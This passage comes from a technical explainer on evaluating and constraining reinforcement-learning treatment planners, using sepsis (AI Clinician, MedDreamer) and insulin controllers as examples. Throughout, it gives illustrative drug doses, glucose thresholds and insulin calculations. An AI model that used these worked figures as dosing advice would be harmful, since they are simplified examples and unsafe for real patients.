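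Data support, meaning how often clinicians gave a treatment to similar patients, shrinks quickly over a sequence of treatments. Suppose 10,000 recorded patients begin in the same state and the policy recommends a dose that 5 percent of them, or 500, received. If the second recommendation is equally unusual, 25 patients remain, and after a third there is about one. The model still returns a prediction for patients treated this way. A transition table groups them with patients who mostly reached the same state through different treatments, and a neural network extrapolates. Zhao therefore treats the distance between a policy and past practice as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment is untested.

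An early attempt at a learned simulator for sepsis ran into all of these problems. In *Sepsis World Model*, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) trained networks on intensive-care records to predict a patient's next state, whether the stay would end, and whether the patient would die. The one-step predictions looked accurate, at about 97 percent for whether a stay would end and 86 to 87 percent for survival. The team then trained a deep Q-network, a model-free learner, on simulated patients.

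When only the final outcome was rewarded, the learned policy clustered around a single action and the simulated stays became unrealistically short. Penalising extreme doses did not fix the length of the stays. Rewarding each improvement in lactate and in a standard organ failure score produced a more realistic mix of treatments, but the stays were still too short. Kiani and colleagues suspected that the simulator had overfitted to a few interventions that happened to precede good outcomes, and that the network that predicted the end of a stay had also overfitted.

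The 97 percent figure is not strong evidence, because if a stay lasts about fourteen steps, as in the AI Clinician's records, a network that always predicted "continue" would be right 93 percent of the time. The remaining errors may look minor, but a learner that receives its main reward at the end of a stay is rewarded for any action after which the simulator wrongly predicts discharge.

### Three ways to score a policy from old records

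Old records contain no patients treated under the new policy, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which takes the records of patients whom clinicians treated without it and estimates how the policy would have performed.

Importance weighting gives more weight to the stays that resemble what the new policy would have done. A common version is

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

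where $G_i$ is the total reward of stay $i$, such as 100 for survival. The fraction compares the probability $\pi$ that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received with the probability $\mu$ that clinicians would choose it. The weight multiplies these fractions over the whole stay.

If the policy allows only one treatment in each state, a stay gets zero weight if the clinician departs from the policy even once. If clinicians agreed with a policy 60 percent of the time, independently at each of about fourteen steps, only about 13 of the AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions would match it throughout. At 30 percent agreement, the expected number would be below 0.001. Researchers can soften the policy so that it sometimes takes other actions, which keeps more stays in the estimate, but they are then evaluating a different policy.

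The stays that do match can have enormous weights. In the 237 states where at most 5 percent of patients had received the AI Clinician's recommended action, one matching step multiplies the weight by at least 20, and two multiply it by at least 400. A few patients can then decide the result. The effective sample size measures this problem:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

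If one stay in a thousand has a weight of 1,000 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4. The estimate is then almost as unstable as an average over four patients.

Model-based evaluation runs the new policy in a patient model and averages the simulated results. Its estimates are stable because researchers can simulate as many patients as they need, but they repeat every systematic mistake in the model. The AI Clinician's table closely matched recorded mortality only for the clinicians' usual treatment, so the match doesn't show that estimates for a new policy are accurate.

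A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with real outcomes. For a single decision, the formula is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat Q\big(s_i, \pi(s_i)\big) + w_i\,\big(G_i - \hat Q(s_i, a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi(s_i)$ is the treatment the policy recommends for patient $i$ and $\hat Q$ is the model's predicted result. The second part adds the difference between what happened to the patient and what the model predicted, multiplied by the importance weight. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right, hence the name. If both are wrong it can fail badly, and large weights make the correction noisy. Where no recorded patient received the recommended treatment, the weights are all zero and only the model's uncorrected prediction remains.

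These methods can agree and all be wrong. In the earlier example of hidden confounding, the planner withheld the drug from everyone, and 30 percent of patients would die under that policy. In the records, 90 of the 500 untreated patients died. Untreated patients were half of the total, so importance weighting counts each of them twice and gives 180 deaths per 1,000, or 18 percent. The patient model also predicts 18 percent. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction, and its correction is zero because untreated patients in the records did die at that rate.

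Zhao recommends reporting several estimates but treating their agreement as a diagnostic, since they share assumptions about what the records contain. Researchers can directly measure how far an estimate is from the true result only when they know that result, as Frost and colleagues did in their simulated diabetes trial.

### Testing a policy inside its own model

The weakest form of model-based evaluation tests a policy in the same model that produced it. If the planner chose a treatment because the model overestimated its benefit, the evaluation will repeat that error in full. Testing the policy in a second model, fitted to different patients, removes most of this effect because the two models' chance errors differ. Confounding or a missing variable will still affect the second model in the same way if its data come from similar records.

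The digital-twin study by Qin and colleagues is a clear example. The team wrote rules for how simulated patients respond to five treatments and generated 10,000 such patients, each described by ten numbers between 0 and 1. They fitted five neural networks to these data to serve as the twin, along with a model of the immediate outcome, and trained several policies on the same data. They then scored the policies in the twin. Their preferred method, which considers only treatments that were reasonably likely in the data, had a mean return of 37.73, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35.26 to 39.47. Three common alternatives had mean returns between 36.70 and 37.51, all within that interval. A fourth, conservative Q-learning, had a mean return of 16.26.

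All five methods scored 0.999 for safety, defined as the share of steps at which the recommended action passed a set of rules on vital signs and drug conflicts. The score therefore doesn't help anyone choose between these very different policies. Staying safe was also easy in the twin, because its equations let each value change by less than 0.05 per step, so a patient cannot suddenly collapse. Oxygen saturation that starts at 0.90 needs at least three steps to fall below 0.80, the level the team treats as critical. A pass rate of 0.999 is also hard to reconcile with rules that check glucose at every step, because almost a third of the patients start outside the permitted range of 0.3 to 0.7 (starting values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2).

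The team wrote the rules that generated the patients, so it could have run each finished policy on those rules and compared its true return with the twin's estimate. No hospital database allows that comparison. In a second experiment, the team generated new patients from an older population, but it reported speed, safety and how often the system asked an expert, not returns. Qin and colleagues list their reliance on the simulator's fidelity as a limitation.

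### MedDreamer's estimated lives saved

*MedDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious planner, fitted to real records from 21,233 adults with sepsis and 21,595 patients on mechanical ventilation. Its patient model takes in each reading together with the time since staff last recorded it, so the data need not be divided into fixed blocks of time with the gaps filled in. The model compresses these inputs into a latent state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the stay continues.

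The team trained the patient model first, then trained the policy in two phases. In phase 1, the policy learned from each recorded stay plus ten simulated steps added at the end, which kept it close to what clinicians did. In phase 2, the model simulated fifteen steps from every state in a stay, and the policy learned only from those simulated steps. This let the policy try treatments that clinicians did not give, so phase 2 depended far more on the patient model.

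Xu and colleagues reported relative reductions in mortality of 20.86 percent for sepsis and 16.00 percent for ventilation, compared with clinicians. If 20 percent of the clinicians' patients died, a reduction of 20.86 percent would lower that to about 16 percent. No patient received MedDreamer's treatment, so the team estimated mortality. It calculated each policy's return from the rewards that the learned model predicted, read an estimated mortality off a plot of mortality against return, and compared that figure with the clinicians' mortality.

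Both stages can inflate the result. The policy was trained to maximise predicted reward, so, like any planner, it tends to choose actions that the reward model overrates. The plot adds the causal assumption that raising the predicted return lowers mortality to match. Patients with high returns may die less often simply because they were less ill to begin with. In sepsis, for example, the reward includes changes in lactate as well as survival. A treatment that lowered lactate without helping the patient would increase the return, and the plot would then show lower mortality.

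The comparison with other methods gives a further reason for doubt:

| Method | Estimated reduction, sepsis | Estimated reduction, ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| MedDreamer | 20.86% | 16.00% |
| Raghu and colleagues' model-based method | 16.07% | 4.14% |
| DreamerV3, a general-purpose world-model method | 8.69% | 13.70% |
| Double DQN | −0.49% | −10.56% |

In DreamerV3's sepsis plot, mortality rose with the return when it should have fallen. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's learned reward did not match patient outcomes. Yet by their own measure, DreamerV3 still reduces sepsis mortality by 8.69 percent. Since the measure can show a reduction in mortality even when the reward is misaligned, it is weak evidence for any of the methods in the table.

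The team also used importance weighting, but mainly to assess phase 1, which stays closer to real data. The best setting had an effective sample size of only 22.88, compared with cohorts of more than 21,000. Lengthening the simulated part of phase 1 from ten steps to fifty lowered the effective sample size to 19.97 and the estimated value from 4.75 to 4.45. Xu and colleagues suggest that too much simulation lets the policy drift from the true dynamics. To assess phase 2, they simulated fifty steps from the fifth step of each stay and added up the predicted rewards. The phase 2 policy scored much higher than the phase 1 policy on this test, but training on simulated rewards should produce that result whether or not the simulation is right.

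The evidence for MedDreamer also includes a comparison of doses. Except in the sickest group, mortality was lowest among patients whose clinicians had given about the dose MedDreamer recommends, and higher among those who received more or less. This V-shaped pattern does not necessarily support the policy, because a rule that recommends the same moderate dose to everyone would also produce it if clinicians reserve unusual doses for unusually ill patients.

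Xu and colleagues describe the mortality reductions as estimates and state that the results depend on the learned reward. But *World Models* (2026), a survey of the wider field, reports that MedDreamer "achieved" relative reductions of 20.9 and 16.0 percent and does not mention that these figures came from a model.

### What old records can rule out

Retrospective evaluation is more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them. Before estimating benefit, researchers can count how many similar patients received the treatment the policy recommends. If hardly anyone did, the records cannot support the policy, however good its predicted result. Researchers must define "similar" using the variables in the record, but they don't need to predict what the treatment would do. The check takes little work and doesn't expose patients to the policy.

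Zhao makes the best case for retrospective studies, arguing that they can rule out policies with poor support, find treatment patterns worth testing and compare ways of setting up the problem before involving patients or staff. He asks researchers to report effective sample sizes and uncertainty intervals and include simple clinical baselines. He also recommends testing on later years and other hospitals, because a random split of one hospital's records hides changes in practice.

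Simple comparisons with real care can also expose a bad policy. Kiani and colleagues found the fault in their sepsis simulator without estimating lives saved, by comparing the length of simulated stays and the mix of treatments with the records.

Good support is not enough to approve a policy. In the confounding example, a policy of withholding the drug from everyone would easily pass a support check, because half the patients had gone without it. The effective sample size is 500 out of 1,000, but the mortality estimate is still 12 percentage points too low. A trial that assigned the drug at random would reveal the error.

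## Limits on the actions a planner may choose

Designers cannot establish from old records that a planner's choices are safe, so they also restrict which actions it may choose. A restriction protects the patient better if the planner cannot violate it in exchange for predicted benefit, and if it still works when the patient model is wrong.

### Four kinds of limit

A hard limit removes actions before the planner starts to search. If $A$ is the full list of treatments, the planner considers only

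$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a \in A : a \le a_{\max}(s)\}$$

where $a_{\max}(s)$ is the highest dose permitted in state $s$. The ceiling can be the same for everyone or change with the patient's state. No predicted benefit can bring a removed action back.

A penalty leaves every action available and lowers the score of the unwanted ones:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, h(s,a)$$

Here $h(s,a)$ is 1 if the designers class the action as hazardous in that state and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The AI Clinician's scale assigns plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death. With a penalty of 30, a safe treatment with a predicted survival of 80 percent scores 60. A hazardous one with a predicted survival of 90 percent scores 80 minus 30, or 50, so the planner chooses the safe one. If the hazardous treatment's predicted survival is 96 percent, it scores 62 and the planner chooses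 it instead. The planner therefore chooses a hazardous treatment over a safe one whenever the predicted gain in survival is more than 15 percentage points. Zhao argues that designers should not express hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards.

A limit on average cost applies to the whole course of treatment. Its usual form is the constrained Markov decision process:

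$$\max \; E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)\Big] \quad \text{such that} \quad E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)\Big] \le d$$

The cost $c$ counts harm at each step, for instance 1 for every hour in low blood sugar, and $d$ is the amount the designers will tolerate. Suppose they allow 1 percent of hours in low blood sugar. If one patient in 50 spends half the time there and the other 49 spend none, the average is 1 percent and the policy passes. Discounting loosens the cap further. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, an episode eight hours away counts for 38 percent of one that happens now. Zhao warns that limits on expected cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe. Many solvers also turn the cap into a penalty and adjust its weight $\lambda$ until the average meets the cap, so the planner can still trade one patient's harm for another's benefit.

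A filter, which engineers also call a shield, checks the action after the planner has chosen it:

$$a_{\text{given}} = \arg\min_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} |a - a_{\text{planned}}|$$

A filter gives the patient the planned dose if it is permitted and the nearest permitted dose otherwise. It can protect patients without retraining the policy. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a filter based on predictions improved the safety of learned insulin policies when the simulated patients' physiology changed. The paper adds that earlier research on such changes looked mainly at reward and left whether safety limits still hold "largely unexplored".

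A filter and a hard limit can permit the same actions and still lead to different treatment. Suppose the rules forbid a large dose. Treatment X gives 90 percent survival if a large dose follows and 60 percent if a moderate dose follows, while treatment Y gives 80 percent without a large dose. A planner with the rule as a hard limit chooses Y. A planner that relies on a filter chooses X because its plan includes the large dose. The filter then blocks that dose, and 60 percent of patients survive. An insulin controller can partly recover from such a mistake because it plans again at every reading, but a policy computed in advance repeats it for every patient.

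### Limits that need no patient model

A fixed maximum dose applies no matter how wrong the patient model is, but the designers have to pick one number for patients with very different needs. A rule that stops insulin when the sensor reads 70 mg/dL or less requires a working sensor but doesn't require a forecast. It acts late, because insulin delivered in the previous hours continues to lower glucose.

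A rule against any dose predicted to bring glucose below 70 mg/dL can block a dose before glucose falls, but it uses the planner's model and so has the same errors. If the model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL and the true drop is 70 mg/dL, the planner chooses too large a dose and the rule allows it. Making the rule a hard constraint does not help, because the planner already follows it and the error is in the prediction.

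A safety check outside the planner may still depend on a model. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* describes an outer safety layer that suspends insulin delivery when active insulin nears a ceiling, by changing the controller's glucose target. The layer needs its own model to estimate how much insulin is active.

### Insulin on board

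Insulin on board is the estimated amount of insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. Controllers track it to prevent stacking, in which a second dose follows before the first has taken effect. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* gives a typical limit, which amounts to

$$\text{maximum dose} = \text{background dose} + \max\Big(0,\; \frac{G - G_{\text{ref}}}{CF} - IOB\Big)$$

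where $G$ is the glucose reading, $G_{\text{ref}}$ the target, $IOB$ the insulin on board and $CF$ the correction factor, the amount by which one unit lowers this person's glucose.

Suppose a person with a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit took 2 units of insulin an hour ago, but a late snack has kept their glucose at 200 mg/dL. Reaching the target of 120 mg/dL takes 2 active units. If insulin fades linearly over four hours, 1.5 units of the earlier dose are still active, so the limit allows only 0.5 more on top of background insulin. A controller that ignored the earlier dose would give another 2 units. The 3.5 active units would then lower glucose by 140 mg/dL, to 60 mg/dL, which is below the safe range.

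This limit needs far less than a full patient model, but it assumes a decay curve and a correction factor. If the same person has been exercising and each unit now lowers glucose by 70 mg/dL, the 2 units the limit allows also bring glucose down to 60. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, point out that a person's response to insulin changes constantly, so the limit has to adapt. Their safety layer adjusts the dose after the controller has calculated it. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, adjust the limit in real time, with separate strategies for fasting and for the hours after a meal. Adaptation makes the limit fit the patient better, but it adds another estimate that can be wrong. The pregnancy controller therefore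 also has a simpler cap on daytime delivery of four times the background rate, whatever the estimate of active insulin.

### The Bern controller's dose bounds

The University of Bern's insulin controller, UniBE, combines several of these limits. At every reading it sets a lower and an upper bound on the doses that the planner may consider:

| Situation | Permitted insulin from the planner |
|---|---|
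| Glucose at 70 mg/dL or lower | None |
| Glucose between 70 and 200 and falling faster than a set rate | None |
| Glucose between 70 and 120, without a fast fall | From zero to the usual background rate |
| Otherwise, insulin on board up to a threshold | From zero to three times the daily background requirement |
| Otherwise, insulin on board above the threshold | From the usual background rate to 1.5 times the daily background requirement |

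The rules in the first three rows use only the sensor reading and its rate of change, so they still work if the patient model is wrong. The last two rows are harder to defend. The threshold for insulin on board is also three times the person's daily need for background insulin. For someone who needs 20 units, that is 60 units active at once, far more than that person would normally have. Unless the team scaled the daily figure down to a single step, these bounds would hardly ever restrain the planner. Naik and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error and warn against setting the multiples too high.

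In simulation, the bounds reduced the effect of mistaken inputs but did not eliminate it. When the virtual patients' background insulin or carbohydrate counts were up to 25 percent too high, they averaged up to 2.7 episodes of low glucose in five days, compared with 0.4 in the easiest scenario.

The bounds cover only the planner's doses. A separate module gives correction doses when glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL, at least three hours after the last announced meal and half an hour after the last correction. These waiting times are limits that need no model, but the dose itself can be large. If glucose is 190 and rising by at least 3 mg/dL a minute, the module adds 100 to the reading, calculates the correction and multiplies it by 1.5. For a person with a correction factor of 40, a target of 120 and no insulin on board, the dose is 6.4 units, compared with 1.75 without these adjustments. Even if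 glucose rises by 100, to 290, 6.4 units would eventually lower it to about 35 unless the person eats more. The simulations barely tested this risk, because corrections made up only 0.3 percent of insulin in the easiest scenario and about 1 percent when the inputs were too low.

### A proof that glucose stays in range

The limits described so far restrict doses rather than glucose, which is what matters to the patient. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical proof that its controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The controller calculates each dose directly from the current state, without planning, and needs only the person's usual fasting glucose. The proof, however, relies on a model of the patient that includes glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of that insulin on glucose.

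The controller first converts glucose into a desired insulin effect, which is zero at or below 125 mg/dL and rises to its maximum at 180 mg/dL. It then calculates the blood insulin needed to produce that effect, and finally the pump rate needed to reach that blood insulin. Each of these three outputs has a fixed maximum. For both insulin effect and blood insulin, the gap between the desired and estimated values must stay within a band that narrows over time. The "tube" is the permitted glucose range, from 70 to 180 mg/dL.

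The proof assumes, for contradiction, that glucose reaches 180 mg/dL for the first time. The controller then commands the maximum insulin effect, which one of the proof's conditions requires to outweigh the largest possible meal. Glucose must therefore be falling, so it cannot have reached 180 from below. At 70 mg/dL, the controller commands no insulin effect, and glucose has to rise on its own. Another condition therefore requires the body's pull towards its fasting level to be stronger than the remaining insulin effect. With the average values in the paper and a fasting level of 80 mg/dL, that pull is only 0.28 mg/dL a minute, so the condition holds only if very little insulin is still acting.

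The guarantee holds if all of the following are true:

- The patient's physiological values lie within known bounds.
- Meals raise glucose no faster than a known maximum. The disturbance can only raise glucose, so exercise fits the proof only if it changes a physiological value within its bounds.
- The errors in the estimated state have known limits. Singh and colleagues use three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about one estimate in 370 falls outside that range, or roughly five a week with a reading every five minutes.
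- Glucose and both insulin quantities start inside their bands.
- The pump and the body can raise and lower insulin fast enough to satisfy the conditions at every stage.

The model also leaves out the sensor's delay and the delay as insulin moves from under the skin into the blood. This is a serious omission because the body absorbs insulin slowly. Singh and colleagues list modeling both delays as future work.

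In 300 three-day simulations with the three-quantity model, glucose never left the range, even when the physiological values varied by 30 percent. The team then ran the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 quantities and six virtual patients. With three unannounced meals a day, glucose was above 180 for 6.6 percent of the time and never below 70. That is a good result without warning of meals, but the proven upper limit did not hold. Singh and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to the simpler model and call extending it an open problem. A conventional linear predictive controller, which had no such proof, also kept glucose in range throughout the two simpler simulations where they compared the methods, but it repeatedly ran the pump at its maximum rate.

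### Safety between decisions

A planner that checks its limits every four hours can miss a dangerous episode in the third hour. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both the treatment and how long to wait before the next decision. At each decision, the system tightens the limit by the most the patient's condition could change during that wait.

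If $g(x)$ is the amount by which a reading exceeds its ceiling (so that negative values are safe), the condition at each decision is

$$g(x_k) + L\left(\frac{e^{\rho\,\delta t} - 1}{\rho}\, b + q\, e^{\rho\,\delta t}\, \bar W\right) \le 0$$

- $\delta t$ is the time until the next decision.
- $b$ is the rate at which the patient is drifting at the start, and $\rho$ is the rate at which that drift can speed up.
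- $\bar W$ is an upper estimate of the chance disturbances during the wait, and $q$ is the patient's sensitivity to them.
- $L$ converts a change in the patient's state into a change in $g$.

If a patient's lactate must not exceed 4 mmol/L, it could rise steadily by 0.3 an hour, and chance disturbances could add at most 0.4 in total, then a four-hour wait requires a margin of 1.6. Lactate must therefore be 2.4 or lower at the start of the wait. A one-hour wait requires a margin of 0.7, so lactate can start as high as 3.3. A patient at 2 could wait four hours, but a patient at 3 would need another check sooner.

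The theorem combines these separate checks into a limit on the probability of a breach during the whole stay. In each interval, the patient may fail to meet the tightened condition or the disturbances may exceed $\bar W$. Eight intervals therefore have 16 possible failures, so to keep the risk of any breach below 5 percent, each may have a probability of at most 0.3 percent (0.05 divided by 16). The guarantee holds only if the upper bounds on drift, acceleration and disturbance are valid, and these bounds come from knowledge of how the patient behaves.

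In practice nobody knows these bounds. Wang and colleagues propose estimating the margin from recorded changes between consecutive measurements, which misses any peak that rises and falls between them. Their experiments use a simpler, constant safety margin. They trained and tested the policies in a learned simulator of a single sepsis patient. With eight intervals, they measured the share of simulated stays that remained within the lactate limit from hour 20 onwards.

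| Training method | System chooses the timing | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| CPO (respects a limit) | 100% | 0.6% |
| PCPO (respects a limit) | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC (no limit) | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO (no limit) | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Flexible timing raised the share for all four methods, but only the two that enforced a limit came close to complete safety. However, this result comes from testing the policies in the simulator used to train them. The lactate ceiling was also very high, at 8.5 mmol/L. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intensive-care staff regard lactate above 2 as abnormal and that mortality is significantly higher above 4. Under the policy with a perfect safety score, the simulated patient's lactate averaged 6.23, so a gravely ill patient counted as safe.

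### What a penalty left in place

The AI Clinician provides the clearest test of a penalty on real records. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each drug. It reports how often each scenario arose among 984,269 decision points and how often clinicians made the hazardous choice. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure in mm Hg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

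| Hazardous choice | Patient's condition | Times the condition arose | Times clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose (above 0.65 µg/kg/min) | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Blood pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | 661 | 356 (54%) |
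| Highest fluid dose (above 240 mL an hour) | Blood pressure 75 or higher, central venous pressure 15 or higher, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians in every scenario, although in the third the difference was not statistically significant. The team then subtracted 30 points for each hazardous choice and retrained the system. They found this figure by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the policy. The totals were:

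| | Hazardous choices | Share of decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| AI Clinician with the penalty | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the penalised version made 12 percent fewer hazardous choices than clinicians. It made 1,150 fewer than the original system, a reduction of 5.7 percent. A hard limit on the same four scenarios would have prevented all the hazardous choices.

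Several features of the method could explain why so many remained. If the retrained system kept the original reward scale, a predicted survival gain of 15 percentage points cancels a penalty of 30, and chance can produce a gain that large. In the earlier example of rare treatments, true mortality was 22.5 percent, but a treatment could easily show no deaths among ten patients. That false advantage is worth 45 reward points, more than the penalty. Grouping patients may also have weakened the penalty. If only a tenth of the patients in a group have a blood pressure below 55, the average penalty for leaving that group untreated is 3 points. A filter that uses each patient's own blood pressure does not have this problem.

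The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either. The original policy came from planning with a transition table, but the team retrained the system with Q-learning, which is model-free. Some of the 1,150 choices may have disappeared because the learning method changed. The trade-off would be the same in a planner, since both methods maximise the reward after subtracting the penalty.

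The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it may have been correcting untreated low blood pressure. A less reassuring explanation is that it was avoiding the penalty for the first scenario, which applies only when the patient receives no vasopressor. Even the smallest dose avoids this penalty, whether or not it raises the blood pressure enough. A hard limit with the same wording would also allow doses that are too small.

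Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty did not substantially reduce performance. Off-policy evaluation gave the penalised policy a median value of 90, the original policy 99.5 and the clinicians 0. On a scale from minus 100 to plus 100, 99.5 would mean that almost no patients die, and 0 that about half do. Neither is believable for records in which 22.5 percent of patients died. Each penalty the penalised policy incurs also automatically lowers its value. These figures therefore can't show whether the penalty reduced survival.

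### When a hard limit does harm

The case for a hard limit is strongest when the forbidden action is almost never right, which is seldom true of doses above a ceiling. The patient described earlier clears 8 litres of blood of a drug each hour, twice the typical 4, and so needs twice the typical dose. After a few blood tests, the software can estimate this clearance well and recommends the right dose. A ceiling of 1.5 times the typical dose would keep the patient at 75 percent of the intended exposure for as long as treatment lasts. If the drug is an antibiotic, that may be too little to control the infection.

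Raising the dose ceiling for everyone would solve this patient's problem but expose others to larger errors. It is better to raise the ceiling for a patient only when there is evidence to support it, for example after two blood tests confirm that the patient clears the drug quickly, or to have a clinician confirm doses above it. The first option again relies on the model, but on a part that has been checked against measurements.

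Two hard limits can also contradict each other. In one of the four scenarios, giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure is a hazard. Festor and colleagues list other hazards that a finished system should consider, including rapid fluid for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. If designers wrote one rule requiring fluid in the first case and another forbidding it in the second, the planner would have no permitted action for a patient with both conditions. The Bern controller's bounds contain a similar conflict. When insulin on board is above the threshold, the planner must give at least the background rate, but when glucose is 70 or lower, it must give nothing. Naik and colleagues present the glucose rule as an addition to the other bounds, so it presumably takes priority, as it should.

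Limits on predicted states run into this problem even without a second rule. If glucose is already heading below 70, no dose can satisfy a rule that keeps it above 70, since the smallest possible dose is zero. Engineers commonly allow a breach $\xi$ at a high price:

$$c(s_k) \le c_{\max} + \xi_k, \quad \xi_k \ge 0, \quad \text{with } M\sum_k \xi_k \text{ subtracted from the objective}$$

When no plan satisfies every rule, a planner that penalizes breaches can return a plan with a small breach instead of no plan. Designers who use this method have to make the penalty $M$ large enough that ordinary benefits cannot outweigh it. Alternatively, they can rank the rules in a fixed order of priority, or have the planner switch to a fallback mode when no permitted action remains.

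The hardest cases are patients for whom the forbidden treatment is correct. After bleeding around the brain, arteries can spasm, and clinicians may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal. This would count as a hazard under the excessive vasopressor scenario. Staff may also deliberately leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but expect that some remained. They also found that untreated low blood pressure was more common in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, which suggests that clinicians sometimes judged it tolerable. For these reasons, the 54 percent in the table does not measure the rate of medical error.

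Some patients need a dose above the usual limit. A penalty on high doses handles these exceptions badly, because the planner will exceed the limit whenever the predicted benefit is large enough, which may have nothing to do with whether the patient is a real exception. A hard limit blocks the higher dose for every patient. If the system only advises, the clinician can order that dose anyway, but if it controls a pump, the patient won't receive it until someone intervenes. Designers can reduce this problem by letting a clinician enter a different blood pressure target for a patient with spasm, so that the limit adjusts before the planner starts.

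## How uncertainty should change the chosen treatment

A dose limit based on uncertainty, unlike a fixed limit, can change with the forecast. The planner gives a lower dose when the possible error is large and a higher one when it is small. How well this protects the patient depends on which errors the uncertainty estimate includes.

### Three reasons a forecast can miss

Patient variability is the difference in response that would remain even if the model were right. The same dose can affect two patients with identical readings differently, or one patient differently from hour to hour. More data doesn't reduce this variability, so a planner has to leave a margin for it, and staff can measure more often.

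Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model itself is right, because the data are scarce or unsuitable. It is largest for rare treatments and unusual patients, and suitable new data reduce it.

Hidden confounding causes a bias that more records from the same clinicians don't remove. A system that estimates its uncertainty from the amount of data will therefore report less uncertainty as records are added, while the bias stays the same.

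### A chance limit on low glucose

A chance limit caps the predicted probability of a bad event, so it turns an estimated spread directly into a dose. Suppose a patient's glucose is 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL), each unit of insulin lowers it by 1.5, and the chance of falling below 4.0 must stay under 5 percent. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, glucose ends more than $1.645\,\sigma$ below the prediction 5 percent of the time. A dose of $u$ units therefore has to satisfy

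$$10 - 1.5\,u - 1.645\,\sigma \ge 4.0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \le \frac{6 - 1.645\,\sigma}{1.5}$$

With a standard deviation of 1.0, the planner may give 2.9 units. With 2.0, it may give only 1.8.

The limit is reliable only if $\sigma$ is accurate. If the planner uses 1.0 and the true value is 2.0, the 2.9-unit dose carries a 20 percent chance of glucose below 4.0 mmol/L instead of 5 percent. An error in the prediction itself is more dangerous. Suppose staff have stopped the patient's feeding, the model still includes it, and glucose ends 2 mmol/L lower than predicted. The average outcome after 2.9 units is then 3.65 instead of 5.65, and the chance of falling below 4.0 is 64 percent, although the planner still reports 5 percent.

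A chance limit also ignores how bad the bad event is. Both doses above meet the same limit, but they carry very different risks of a severe low:

| | Standard deviation 1.0, dose 2.9 units | Standard deviation 2.0, dose 1.8 units |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose afterwards | 5.65 mmol/L | 7.3 mmol/L |
| Chance of falling below 4.0 | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of falling below 2.2 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The patient whose response varies more gets less insulin and ends with higher glucose on average, but is almost twenty times as likely to have severely low glucose. Designers who care about severe lows need a separate limit on that risk.

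### Estimating the spread

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually on different random samples of the records or from different random starting points. If model $k$ of $K$ predicts an average $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_k$. The left-hand sum estimates patient variability, and the right-hand sum measures how much the models disagree. Suppose five models put the effect of one unit of insulin at 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 mmol/L, and each expects a spread of 1.0. Their disagreement grows with the dose. Treating the total as normally distributed, the largest permitted dose falls from 2.9 to 2.6 units.

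Researchers often build ensembles with the bootstrap, which makes each model's training set by drawing patients from the records at random, with repeats. This can fail where the data are thinnest. In the earlier example, some rare treatments showed no deaths among ten patients, although the true mortality was 22.5 percent. Every bootstrap sample of ten survivors also contains only survivors, so every simple frequency estimate puts mortality at zero and the models agree completely.

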